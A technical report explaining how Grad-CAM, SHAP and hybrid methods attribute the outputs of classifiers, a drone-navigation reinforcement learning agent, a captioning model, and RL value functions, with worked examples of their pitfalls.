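# Explaining generative models and reinforcement learning agents with Grad-CAM, SHAP and their combinations

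## How Grad-CAM and SHAP explain a classifier

Grad-CAM and SHAP show which parts of an input influenced a machine-learning model's output. Both were first developed for models that give one answer per input, especially classifiers, which return a score for each of a fixed set of classes. When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", Grad-CAM produces a heat map that is bright over the regions that raised the "dog" score. SHAP assigns a signed number to each input feature, which in a photograph can be a single pixel or a larger patch. Both results are attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a number the model computes. That number, here the "dog" score, is called the explained quantity.

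Researchers have since applied both methods to models that generate text or images, or that act step by step in an environment. The meaning of the scores then depends on details that are easy to ignore with a classifier, so it helps to understand the classifier case thoroughly first.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each channel of a convolutional layer slides a small filter over the previous layer's output and produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the grid is coarse, often 14 by 14 cells, and the patterns tend to be parts of objects rather than edges. Many networks then pass these grids to fully connected layers, which mix all the cells and discard the patterns' locations.

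Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, found that a small change of design keeps the positions. They removed the fully connected layers and had the network add up each activation map over all its cells, then compute every class score as a weighted sum of those totals. Write $A_k(i,j)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$ and $w_k^c$ for the learned weight of channel $k$ in the score of class $c$. The score is

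$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i,j).$$

The second form adds the same terms in a different order, so that each inner sum belongs to a single cell. These inner sums, laid out on the grid, form the class activation map, or CAM. The values in the map add up exactly to the class score, so each value is that cell's share of the score. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph gives the heat map. For one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the rounded top and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

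A CAM requires rebuilding and retraining the classifier, and Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy drop by 1 to 2% in most cases. AlexNet, an early image classifier, lost the most accuracy and needed two additional convolutional layers to recover it.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by reading the channel weights off the gradient. The gradient of a score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly. Their procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass and takes the class score $y^c$ before the softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities. A backward pass then gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every activation map. Averaging those gradients over the $Z$ cells of a map gives one weight per channel:

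$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}.$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i,j)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z).$$

Bilinear interpolation enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the photograph by filling in values between neighbouring cells. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the regions that support the class, since without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. Because of the ReLU, the maps never show evidence against a class.

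On a network of the kind Zhou and colleagues built, the score is linear in the activations, and its gradient with respect to every cell of channel $k$ is $w_k^c$. The average of these gradients is also $w_k^c$, so Grad-CAM returns the CAM with its negative cells set to zero. (If the network averages each map instead of summing it, all weights shrink by the same factor, which doesn't change the picture.) In other networks, the layers above the activation maps are nonlinear, and the weights describe only the slope of the score at this input. The cells of the map then no longer add up to the score, even before the ReLU discards the negative ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that where a model's output has levelled off, a feature can have a gradient near zero even though a large change to it would alter the prediction. They make this point about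 plain gradient maps, but Grad-CAM can have the same problem because its weights are averages of gradients.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's maps on the ImageNet localization benchmark, where the photographs come with boxes around the objects. They drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and counted an error when the class or the box was wrong. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 network had an error rate of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt version. With five guesses, CAM was slightly better, at 45.14% against 46.41%. Grad-CAM therefore localized objects about as well as CAM while keeping the better classifier. The original network misclassified 30.38% of images on its first guess, compared with 33.40% for the rebuilt one. But the benchmark measures overlap with the object, so if a classifier recognized boats by the water around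 them, a heat map that correctly showed this would score badly. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what influences the model, needs other tests, such as sanity checks that scramble the network's weights.

According to the original Grad-CAM paper, the same steps work when $y^c$ is any differentiable quantity, such as a class score or the score of a word in a caption.

### The Shapley value

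SHAP is based on a solution Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to a problem in game theory, how to divide what a group of players earns among them. Let $v(S)$ be what a coalition $S$ would earn without the other players. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount by which the total rises when they join. This credit depends on who joined before, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

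For a model, the players are the input features, and the coalition value $v(S)$ is the quantity being explained when only the features in $S$ are known. Suppose a classifier has two features, A and B, and gives the class a probability of 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.6 with only A known, 0.3 with only B known, and 0.9 with both known.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
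| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A receives 0.5 and B receives 0.2, which add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. Each feature adds more when it comes second, because the two together contribute 0.2 more than the sum of what each contributes alone. The averaging splits this extra 0.2 equally between them.

With a set $N$ of $n$ features the same average reads

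$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before feature $i$.

Shapley showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, state as follows:

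- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. For attributions in general the usual name is completeness.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of their values in the two.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third. The party with 2 seats therefore has as much voting power as each of the others.

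Calculating the formula exactly requires the value of all $2^n$ coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Anything the size of an image or a paragraph therefore requires an approximation. A more basic problem is that the example assumed the probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 without showing how to obtain them. A trained classifier needs a complete input and has no way to represent "B unknown".

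### What stands in for a missing feature

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and with it a definition of the coalition value. Keep the known features at their actual values $x_S$, fill in the rest with values that could plausibly accompany them, and average the model's output $f$ over the possibilities:

$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

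That average is hard to compute, because it requires knowing how every group of features depends on every other. Lundberg and Lee therefore allow a simplification. If the features were independent, one could draw the missing ones without looking at the known ones:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. If the model were also linear, a single average input could take the place of all the draws.

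*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) names the two kinds of removal after the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. On-manifold removal draws the missing features given the known ones. Off-manifold removal draws them independently of the known ones, which splices together pieces of different inputs. In the paper's example, some pixels of a handwritten digit stay and the others come from random other digits, so the resulting images don't look like digits. Standard implementations of SHAP nevertheless use off-manifold removal. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) separates two forms of off-manifold removal. One draws all the missing features together from a real example, which keeps them consistent with each other. The other draws each missing feature separately and strays further from the data.

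A classifier may behave oddly on such splices. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". If features are removed by blacking out pixels, the explanation for a photograph of a dog will partly reflect that tendency. Frye and colleagues measured the resulting errors on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They trained a model to spot outliers that differed from normal examples in 5 of 20 features, and counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five highest scores. The model made no mistakes. With off-manifold removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had minimal noise and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. On-manifold removal did far better at every noise level.

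On-manifold removal, however, can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a model that returns its first feature and ignores the second. Both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability, and the input to explain is two ones. With off-manifold removal, the first feature gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. With on-manifold removal, each gets 0.25, because knowing the second feature is enough to infer the first. Which result is preferable depends on whether the aim is to explain the model's computation or the information its inputs carry. The two kinds of removal agree when the features are independent.

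The simplest option is to fill every gap with values from one fixed input $r$, called the reference input or baseline, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. The reference stands for "nothing present". Common choices are all zeros, the average of the training data or, for images, a blurred copy. Sarpong and Commey show how much the attributions depend on this choice, using a model that multiplies two numbers. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. With the reference (0, 0), each number gets half the credit. With (1, 0), the second number gets all of it, because only that number differs from the reference. Both answers are valid because each explains the change in output from a different reference.

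An all-black reference image can hide the importance of dark pixels. A pixel that is already black equals its reference value, so removing it changes nothing and its score must be zero, however much the model depends on it. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) found that dark pixels that plainly belonged to the object got almost no credit in a network trained on small photographs. When they averaged over 1,000 random training images as references, those pixels got a large share. They also explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When the reference group was the general population, his age and sex contributed most. When it was other older men, his sex no longer contributed, his age counted for less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

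### Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP

Once the coalition value is settled, the remaining task is to estimate the Shapley values without visiting all $2^n$ coalitions. One can sample random orders and average. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does it by regression instead. It evaluates the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a simple formula, a constant plus one number per known feature, by weighted least squares. A coalition of $m$ out of $n$ features gets the weight

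$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{m}\,m\,(n-m)},$$

which is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to match those two exactly. With all coalitions included, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values. The two-feature example shows it working. The constant must be 0.2 and the two numbers must add up to 0.7. The coalitions of A alone and B alone, with equal weights, pull towards 0.4 and 0.1. These fall short of 0.7 by 0.2, and least squares divides the shortfall evenly to give 0.5 and 0.2, as before.

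Kernel SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs and needs many evaluations. DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and a reference, then traces the difference in output back through the layers. Each unit gets a multiplier, the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Multiplying these along each path and adding up the paths, as in the chain rule, gives a multiplier for each input feature. That multiplier times the feature's change from the reference is the feature's share of the difference in output.

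DeepLIFT's attributions always sum to the change in output, but they need not equal the Shapley values. Take a single unit that computes $\max(0,\, 2a + b - 2)$, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The expression inside rises by 3, from −2 to 1, while the output rises by 1, from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's standard rule therefore multiplies each input's contribution to the expression by 1/3, which gives $a$ 2/3 and $b$ 1/3. The exact Shapley values are 1/2 each, because changing either input alone leaves the output at zero.

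Lundberg and Lee's first version of DeepSHAP used the average input as its single reference. Chen and colleagues proved that off-manifold Shapley values are the average of many attributions, each against one reference input from the data, and rebuilt DeepSHAP to average attributions in this way. Its scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the references. The scores are exact if every component of the model is linear and approximate otherwise. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators, so averaging over more references will not remove the error. Chen and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for debugging and finding leads to investigate, and more exact methods for high-stakes uses.

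SHAP scores are in the units of the quantity being explained and are measured relative to a stated baseline. Grad-CAM maps have neither those units nor a stated baseline, so anyone combining the two methods has to account for the difference.

### Agents and generative models

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. Beechey and colleagues follow the standard description, in which the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted: $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is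 0.9 and the only reward is a 1 on the third step, the return is 0.81. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. Agents usually have to learn an estimate of this function, and the estimate can be wrong.

Generative models produce new data. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) briefly describes the four families that come up repeatedly in this report. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an input into a short vector and a decoder that reconstructs the input from it. Training also pushes these vectors towards a known distribution, so the decoder can turn a new vector drawn from that distribution into a new output. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other, a generator that turns random vectors into outputs and a discriminator that learns to distinguish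 those outputs from real data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that is added to images little by little during training. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and denoising it in many steps, often guided by a text prompt. An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the prefix (the tokens it has already generated) to compute a probability for every possible next token, then adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats.

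### What a classifier supplies

Grad-CAM and SHAP rely on four convenient properties of classifiers. A classifier has one obvious number to explain, the score of the predicted class. It computes this score in one forward pass, so getting the gradients takes a single backward pass, and scoring an input with some features replaced takes one evaluation. The inputs come from a data distribution, which provides replacement values for the removed features. Finally, the data usually include a label, and sometimes a box around the object, that can be used to check the explanation.

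An image generator returns thousands of pixel values and no score, and a language model returns a separate probability for every token of its text. For an agent, the action probability, the predicted return and the actual return are all reasonable things to explain. VAE decoders and GAN generators produce their output in one pass, but diffusion models and language models take many, and an agent's return depends on a long series of passes with the environment's responses in between. Removing an input is easy for the random vector fed to a GAN, because its distribution is known. It is harder for a language model, whose inputs include its own earlier output, or for an agent, whose policy determines which states it meets. There is also seldom a single correct sentence, picture or action to use as the label.

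## Combining Grad-CAM and SHAP in one explanation

Grad-CAM is fast but needs a convolutional layer, while SHAP accepts any kind of input but is slow on images. Hybrid explanations try to get the advantages of both. There are three main ways to build one:

- Weight the activation maps with Shapley values instead of Grad-CAM's averaged gradients.
- Use one method for each type of input, such as a heat map for a camera image and SHAP values for other sensor readings.
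- Compute both explanations separately and show them side by side.

Work on classifiers shows most clearly what Shapley values add to a heat map.

### Shapley values in a classifier's heat map

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) treat each channel of the last convolutional layer as a player in a cooperative game. They remove a channel by setting its activation map to zero, and a coalition's value is the class score that the later layers compute from the channels that remain. Each channel's weight in the heat map is its Shapley value.

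Jung and Oh first estimated these values by sampling random orders, and checked whether better estimates gave better maps. For each photograph, they kept only the regions that the heat map highlighted and measured how far the class probability fell, counting any rise as zero. On PASCAL VOC, the average drop was 22.93% with one sampled order, 17.53% with ten and 16.71% with a hundred. On ImageNet, it fell only from 28.16% to 27.48%. Because sampling is slow, they also built LIFT-CAM, which gets its estimates from DeepLIFT in a single backward pass. These estimates are exact when the layers above the activation maps are linear, as in ResNet classifiers.

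*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the cells of the grid as players instead of the channels. It removes a cell by replacing its activations with the average of the whole feature map. The cells' Shapley values, enlarged to the size of the photograph, form the heat map, so the method needs no channel weights. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average drop was 28.0%, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM. But Score-CAM, an earlier method that uses neither gradients nor Shapley values, had already reached 31.5%, so most of the improvement over Grad-CAM did not require Shapley values. The share of the heat map that fell inside the box around the object hardly changed, from 39.95% to 40.45% on VGG-16. The method also takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders, which on a 14 by 14 grid would mean about two million evaluations of the upper layers for one photograph.

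Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, avoids sampling altogether. His method, ShapleyCAM, also starts from cells as players, but it replaces the upper layers with an approximation that uses only their slope and curvature at the actual activations. For this approximation the Shapley value of cell $j$ has a formula:

$$\phi_j \approx \sum_k \Big(g_k(j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_k(j)\Big) A_k(j).$$

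Here $g_k(j)$ is the gradient of the explained quantity with respect to the activation of channel $k$ at that cell. The curvature term $h_k(j)$ estimates how much this gradient changes as all activations go from zero to their actual values. The bracket therefore estimates the gradient halfway between zero and the actual activations. ShapleyCAM averages these corrected gradients over each channel and then proceeds like Grad-CAM.

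On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a combined score for map quality rose by only 0.12 or 0.13 points on each of four ResNets, for example from 78.64 to 78.77 on ResNet-50. Random channel weights scored 48.77 on that network. Cai's theory suggests a reason for the small gain. Many networks apply global average pooling to the last activation maps, which reduces each map to its average, and follow it with a single linear layer. In such a network, plain CAM already gives every cell its Shapley value for the raw class score, up to a constant factor. ShapleyCAM was still fast, taking 40 minutes for the whole set on ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM.

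### A drone controller with two kinds of input

Using both methods makes more sense for an agent that combines a camera image with other measurements than for a classifier that takes only a photograph as input, where a second method adds little. He, Aouf and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, trained a neural network to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, around obstacles to a goal.

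The network receives a depth image ten times a second, in which each pixel gives the distance to the surface in front of the camera. It also receives six state features: the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, its horizontal and vertical speeds, and its rate of turn. The network outputs three continuous commands, for forward speed, vertical speed and rate of turn. He and colleagues trained it in a simulated field 200 metres across, with stones as obstacles and goals 70 metres from the start. The reward increased with progress towards the goal and decreased if the drone came within 5 metres of an obstacle. After about 1,000 training flights, the drone reached the goal in about 75% of attempts.

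This network has no class score, so He and colleagues explain each of the three commands separately. Global average pooling turns each activation map from the end of the convolutional part into one number. These pooled image features enter the fully connected layers together with the six state features. He and colleagues apply DeepSHAP here, with all of these features as the players, so the image and state features get scores on the same scale.

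The method that He and colleagues call SHAP-CAM turns the scores of the image features into a heat map. It multiplies each activation map by the SHAP value of its pooled feature, and the sum shows which parts of the depth image mattered for that command. Despite its name, SHAP-CAM is closer to LIFT-CAM than to Shap-CAM, because its players are channels rather than cells. The scores of the state features become text that names the features behind the command. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also covers agents explained with Grad-CAM alone, describes the same split between image and text.

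DeepSHAP needs a reference input. He and colleagues chose a depth image taken at the target height with no obstacles in view, together with the state of a drone that has just taken off and is 70 metres from the goal, facing it, with zero speed. The network then outputs a forward speed of 3.71 m/s, a vertical speed of −0.03 m/s and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. The SHAP values divide up the difference between the current command and this reference output.

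The wording of the text depends on the same reference. A forward speed well below 3.71 m/s appears as "slow down", one well above it as "speed up", and one close to it as maintaining the current state. He and colleagues show three moments from one flight:

| Step | Description of the commands | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow down, keep altitude, turn right | Angle to the goal |
| 53 | Slow down, climb, turn right | Image features |
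| 89 | Slow down, climb, turn left | Image features |

At step 0 the flight has only just begun, so "slow down" is misleading. It means that the network commanded less than 3.71 m/s, whatever the drone's speed at the time. The turns have a similar problem, because a command to fly straight is 4.15 degrees per second to the left of the reference. Some feature must therefore get credit for a leftward change even though the drone does not turn.

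For step 53, He and colleagues looked at individual activation maps to see what the image features respond to. The channel that contributed most to slowing down was active along the left and right edges of a stone. The main channel for climbing was active over the stone and some ground, and the main channel for turning right was active over the stone's right edge and the free space beside it. These are plausible reasons for each command, but He and colleagues inferred them by looking at the maps. They did not, for example, erase the stone's right edge from the depth image to see whether the drone stopped turning right.

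They also summarized the SHAP values over 20 flights, totalling 2,858 steps. Two image features contributed most to forward speed, followed by the drone's current forward speed. The angle to the goal contributed most to the rate of turn, and its SHAP value rose with the angle. The faster the drone was already turning, the more its current rate of turn pushed the command the other way. This is what one would expect from a controller that turns towards its goal without overshooting. *ReShap* (2026) goes further in explaining an agent as a whole, computing SHAP values over 1,000 episodes per environment and training a simpler, interpretable policy to imitate the agent.

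He and colleagues acknowledge that some of their explanations make no sense. They attribute this to the trained network, which they call "not perfect enough", and plan to use the explanations to improve it. But a poor explanation method can also produce senseless explanations of a sound network. DeepSHAP is only approximate here, because the fully connected layers are nonlinear. The 2020 paper reports no test of faithfulness that could separate the two causes, and its outdoor flights around a tree tested only the controller. The SHAP values also explain only the drone's commands, not how well it performs. The journal version, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning* (He, Aouf and Song, 2021), stresses that each explanation takes a single backward pass, which is fast enough to make explanations during flight practical.

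*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) uses SHAP values to detect attacks on another drone agent. The attacks made small changes to the agent's depth images, calculated to push the drone off course, and cut the share of completed courses from 97% to 35%. One detector used DeepSHAP values for all 163,840 numbers in the image input and recognized attacks with 80% accuracy. A second detector used the SHAP values of only 48 numbers in a hidden layer, followed them over ten time steps, and reached 91% while running faster. SHAP values for features inside the network can thus take less time to compute than those for pixels and still carry useful information, though the second detector also used data from a longer stretch of each flight. Its accuracy is not evidence that the SHAP values are faithful, because a detector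 can work as long as they change in a recognizable way during an attack.

### What a SHAP-weighted map adds up to

A small example shows a drawback of weighting activation maps by SHAP values. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic does not come from any of the papers. Suppose a model has two channels, and its output is 0.3 times the average activation of channel 1 plus 0.8 times the average activation of channel 2. The averages are 2 and 0.5, so the output is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. With a reference of zero, the SHAP values are the two terms of this sum, 0.6 and 0.4.

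Channel 2 has the larger weight, 0.8 against 0.3, but channel 1 has the larger SHAP value. Both rankings are correct, because the weight is how much the output would rise if the channel's average activation rose by one, while the SHAP value is the channel's share of the current output.

Now suppose the grid has two cells. Channel 1 is active only in the left cell and channel 2 only in the right one.

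| | Left cell | Right cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation of channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plain CAM, weights 0.3 and 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| SHAP-weighted map, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The plain CAM map averages to the output, 1.0. The SHAP-weighted map averages to 1.4, because each SHAP value already includes the channel's average activation, and multiplying it by the activation map counts the activation twice. Completeness holds for the channels, whose SHAP values add up to 1.0, but not for the pixels. Scaling down the whole map would correct the average but not the proportions. The left cell is six times as bright as the right one in the SHAP-weighted map, but only 1.5 times as bright in the plain CAM map, which matches their actual shares of the output, 0.6 and 0.4.

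The double counting also makes the SHAP-weighted map depend on an arbitrary scale. A network could make channel 1's activations ten times as large and give the channel a tenth of the weight. Its output, SHAP values and plain CAM map would stay the same, but channel 1 would become ten times as bright in the SHAP-weighted map.

A simple fix is to divide each SHAP value by the channel's average activation before using it as a weight. This recovers the original weights, $0.6/2 = 0.3$ and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. XGrad-CAM, one of the methods Cai compares, divides by the activations in a similar way.

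The drone's heat maps have the same double counting, and their reference scene adds another complication. Each SHAP value here measures how a pooled feature differs from its value in the obstacle-free scene, whereas the activation map shows where the channel is active now. For example, if a channel responds to open space, a stone that blocks part of the view lowers its average activation, and the SHAP value reflects this loss. The heat map, however, would mark the remaining open space, not the stone.

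Showing the two methods' results side by side avoids the double counting, because neither result is used to compute the other. Hickling and colleagues describe the drone controller's explanation this way, as SHAP values accompanied by a Grad-CAM map, although the 2020 paper uses SHAP-weighted maps. With separate displays, the reader has to combine the results. The two-channel example shows that rankings by gradient and by SHAP value can disagree even when both are exact, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Agreement is only weak confirmation, since both methods may explain the same badly chosen quantity.

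### Image regions for a model that writes captions

Hybrids also exist for generative models, including diffusion models. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) studies OFA, a model that can caption an image or answer a question about it. Here the activation maps determine the players, which are the features that SHAP assigns values to, whereas in the drone controller SHAP values set the weights of the activation maps.

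SHAP for images usually divides the picture into square patches, which cut across objects. Cafagna and colleagues instead take their regions from OFA's visual backbone, the part of the model that processes the image. Its last layer gives a list of channel activations for each cell of a grid. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates these activations as a mixture of $k$ recurring patterns, with no negative amounts. Each pattern has a map of how strongly it occurs in each cell. Enlarging this map and keeping the parts above a threshold gives a region of the image. Any parts of the image left uncovered form one extra region. For a photograph of someone drinking, three of the ten patterns matched the face, the glass and the shirt. Many of the others followed the edges and corners of the picture, so the regions reflect what the backbone has learned and don't always match what a person would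 pick out.

With so few regions, the Shapley values can be computed by evaluating every coalition. Ten patterns and the extra region give $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ coalitions, while a grid of 16 by 16 patches would give $2^{256}$.

A caption has no single score to divide up, so Cafagna and colleagues constructed one. OFA first writes a caption for the full image, and a language model turns this caption into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. For each coalition $S$, they hide all the other regions, let OFA write a new caption, and compare the two embeddings:

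$$v(S) = \cos\big(E(f(x)),\, E(f(x_S))\big).$$

Here $f$ is the captioning model, $E$ gives the embedding, and $x_S$ is the image with only the regions in $S$ visible. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. A region therefore gets a high score if revealing it tends to bring the caption closer in meaning to the original caption. One calculation covers the whole caption, whereas the usual approach needs a separate one for every token. But the scores depend on the embedding as well as on OFA. If the embedding places "a dog on a beach" close to "a cat on a beach", the region with the animal will get a low score, even if hiding it changes the most important word.

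The last step multiplies each region's Shapley value by the map of its pattern, so the region is brightest where the pattern is strongest. As with SHAP-weighted maps, the scores add up over the players but not the pixels.

Fourteen AI researchers rated explanations for 40 images on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better. On average, they found the new regions more detailed than square patches (2.18 against 2.46) and more satisfying (2.32 against 2.51). The two scored about the same on completeness (2.50 against 2.48), which meant whether the highlighted areas covered everything relevant to the caption. The raters agreed only weakly, and their ratings measure how good an explanation looks, not whether it is faithful. For about 10% of the images, the two ways of dividing the picture led to partly conflicting explanations, even though the model, its answer and the explained quantity were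 the same.

### What a hybrid can repair

The clearest benefit of a hybrid is covering mixed inputs. The drone's speed and its angle to the goal never pass through a convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM cannot attribute the drone's actions to them. At step 0, the angle to the goal accounted for the turn. Because Grad-CAM maps are usually scaled to full brightness, a map of that moment could still have shown a bright region in the depth image, suggesting that the drone was turning because of something it saw.

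Shapley values can also help where gradients fail because the output has levelled off. In an example from He and colleagues, the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but the Shapley value of $x$, measured from a reference of 0, is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

A hybrid explanation still depends on which output quantity it explains. Cai demonstrates this with a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. When he explained the raw score for "tiger cat", Grad-CAM highlighted the dog as well. When he explained the probability after the softmax, the dog disappeared from the map, because evidence for the dog lowers the probability of the cat. On another photograph, the network gave "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, so the gradient of the probability almost vanished and the map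 missed the animal. The raw score worked there. Cai chooses the sum of the raw score and the logarithm of the probability because of how the maps behave. The Shapley axioms apply equally to all three quantities, so they give no reason to prefer one.

Researchers also still have to choose the reference. An absent feature means a channel set to zero in LIFT-CAM, a cell set to the average activation in Shap-CAM, and an empty scene at take-off in the drone controller. If He and colleagues had instead averaged over scenes from recorded flights, "slow down" would have meant flying slower than usual, and the image features would have received credit only for how the current view differed from a typical one.

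## Explaining an agent's action, its predicted return or its actual return

When a self-driving car turns right at a junction, one can ask why it turned right, why its value function predicts a good return from there, or what allows it to earn that return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) works out Shapley values for each question, in a framework called SVERL, and shows that the answers can differ. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues extended SVERL and named the three quantities it explains behaviour, predictions and outcomes.

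### Three coalition values

The players are the features of the current state, such as an agent's x and y coordinates on a grid. SVERL removes the unknown features on-manifold, using the states the agent visits in place of a dataset. $C$ is the set of known features, and $s_C$ denotes their values in the state $s$. $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following the policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given that the known features have the values $s_C$. This probability depends on how often the agent visits each state.

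For behaviour, the explained quantity is the action probability $\pi(s,a)$. The coalition value is the average probability of that action over all states that match the known features:

$$v_{\text{beh}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a).$$

An agent that is given only its column on a grid therefore acts as it does on average in that column. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all rules that use only the features in $C$, this one has the lowest mean squared error relative to the original policy.

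For predictions, the explained quantity is $\hat v(s)$, the value function's estimate of the return. The coalition value averages this estimate over the same states:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v(s').$$

For outcomes, the explained quantity is the return that the agent really earns from $s$, averaged over chance events. Here the coalition value comes from changing the policy and measuring what the changed policy earns:

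$$v_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right], \qquad \mu(s_t,a) = \begin{cases} v_{\text{beh}}(C) & \text{if } s_t = s,\\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whenever the agent is in state $s$, it observes only the features in $C$ and chooses its action with the averaged probabilities. In every other state, it observes all features and follows its original policy.

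If the value function is accurate, the predicted and actual returns are equal when all features are known. They differ only when a feature is missing, because its absence changes the agent's actions in $v_{\text{out}}$ but not in $v_{\text{pred}}$.

### Why SHAP on a value function does not explain performance

Applying SHAP to the value function looks like a good way to find out which features an agent needs in order to perform well. The reasoning is roughly this:

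1. An agent's performance is the return it earns.
2. An accurate value function gives the expected return from each state.
3. SHAP divides the value function's output among the features of the state.
4. Therefore, a feature with a large score matters for performance, and a feature with a score of zero does not.

The premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. If a feature matters for performance, the agent would earn a different return without it. It would often act differently, but SHAP does not measure the return from those different actions. SHAP only averages outputs of the value function, each of which is the expected return of an agent that sees every feature and follows the original policy. The scores therefore measure how much each feature helps to predict the return of a fully informed agent.

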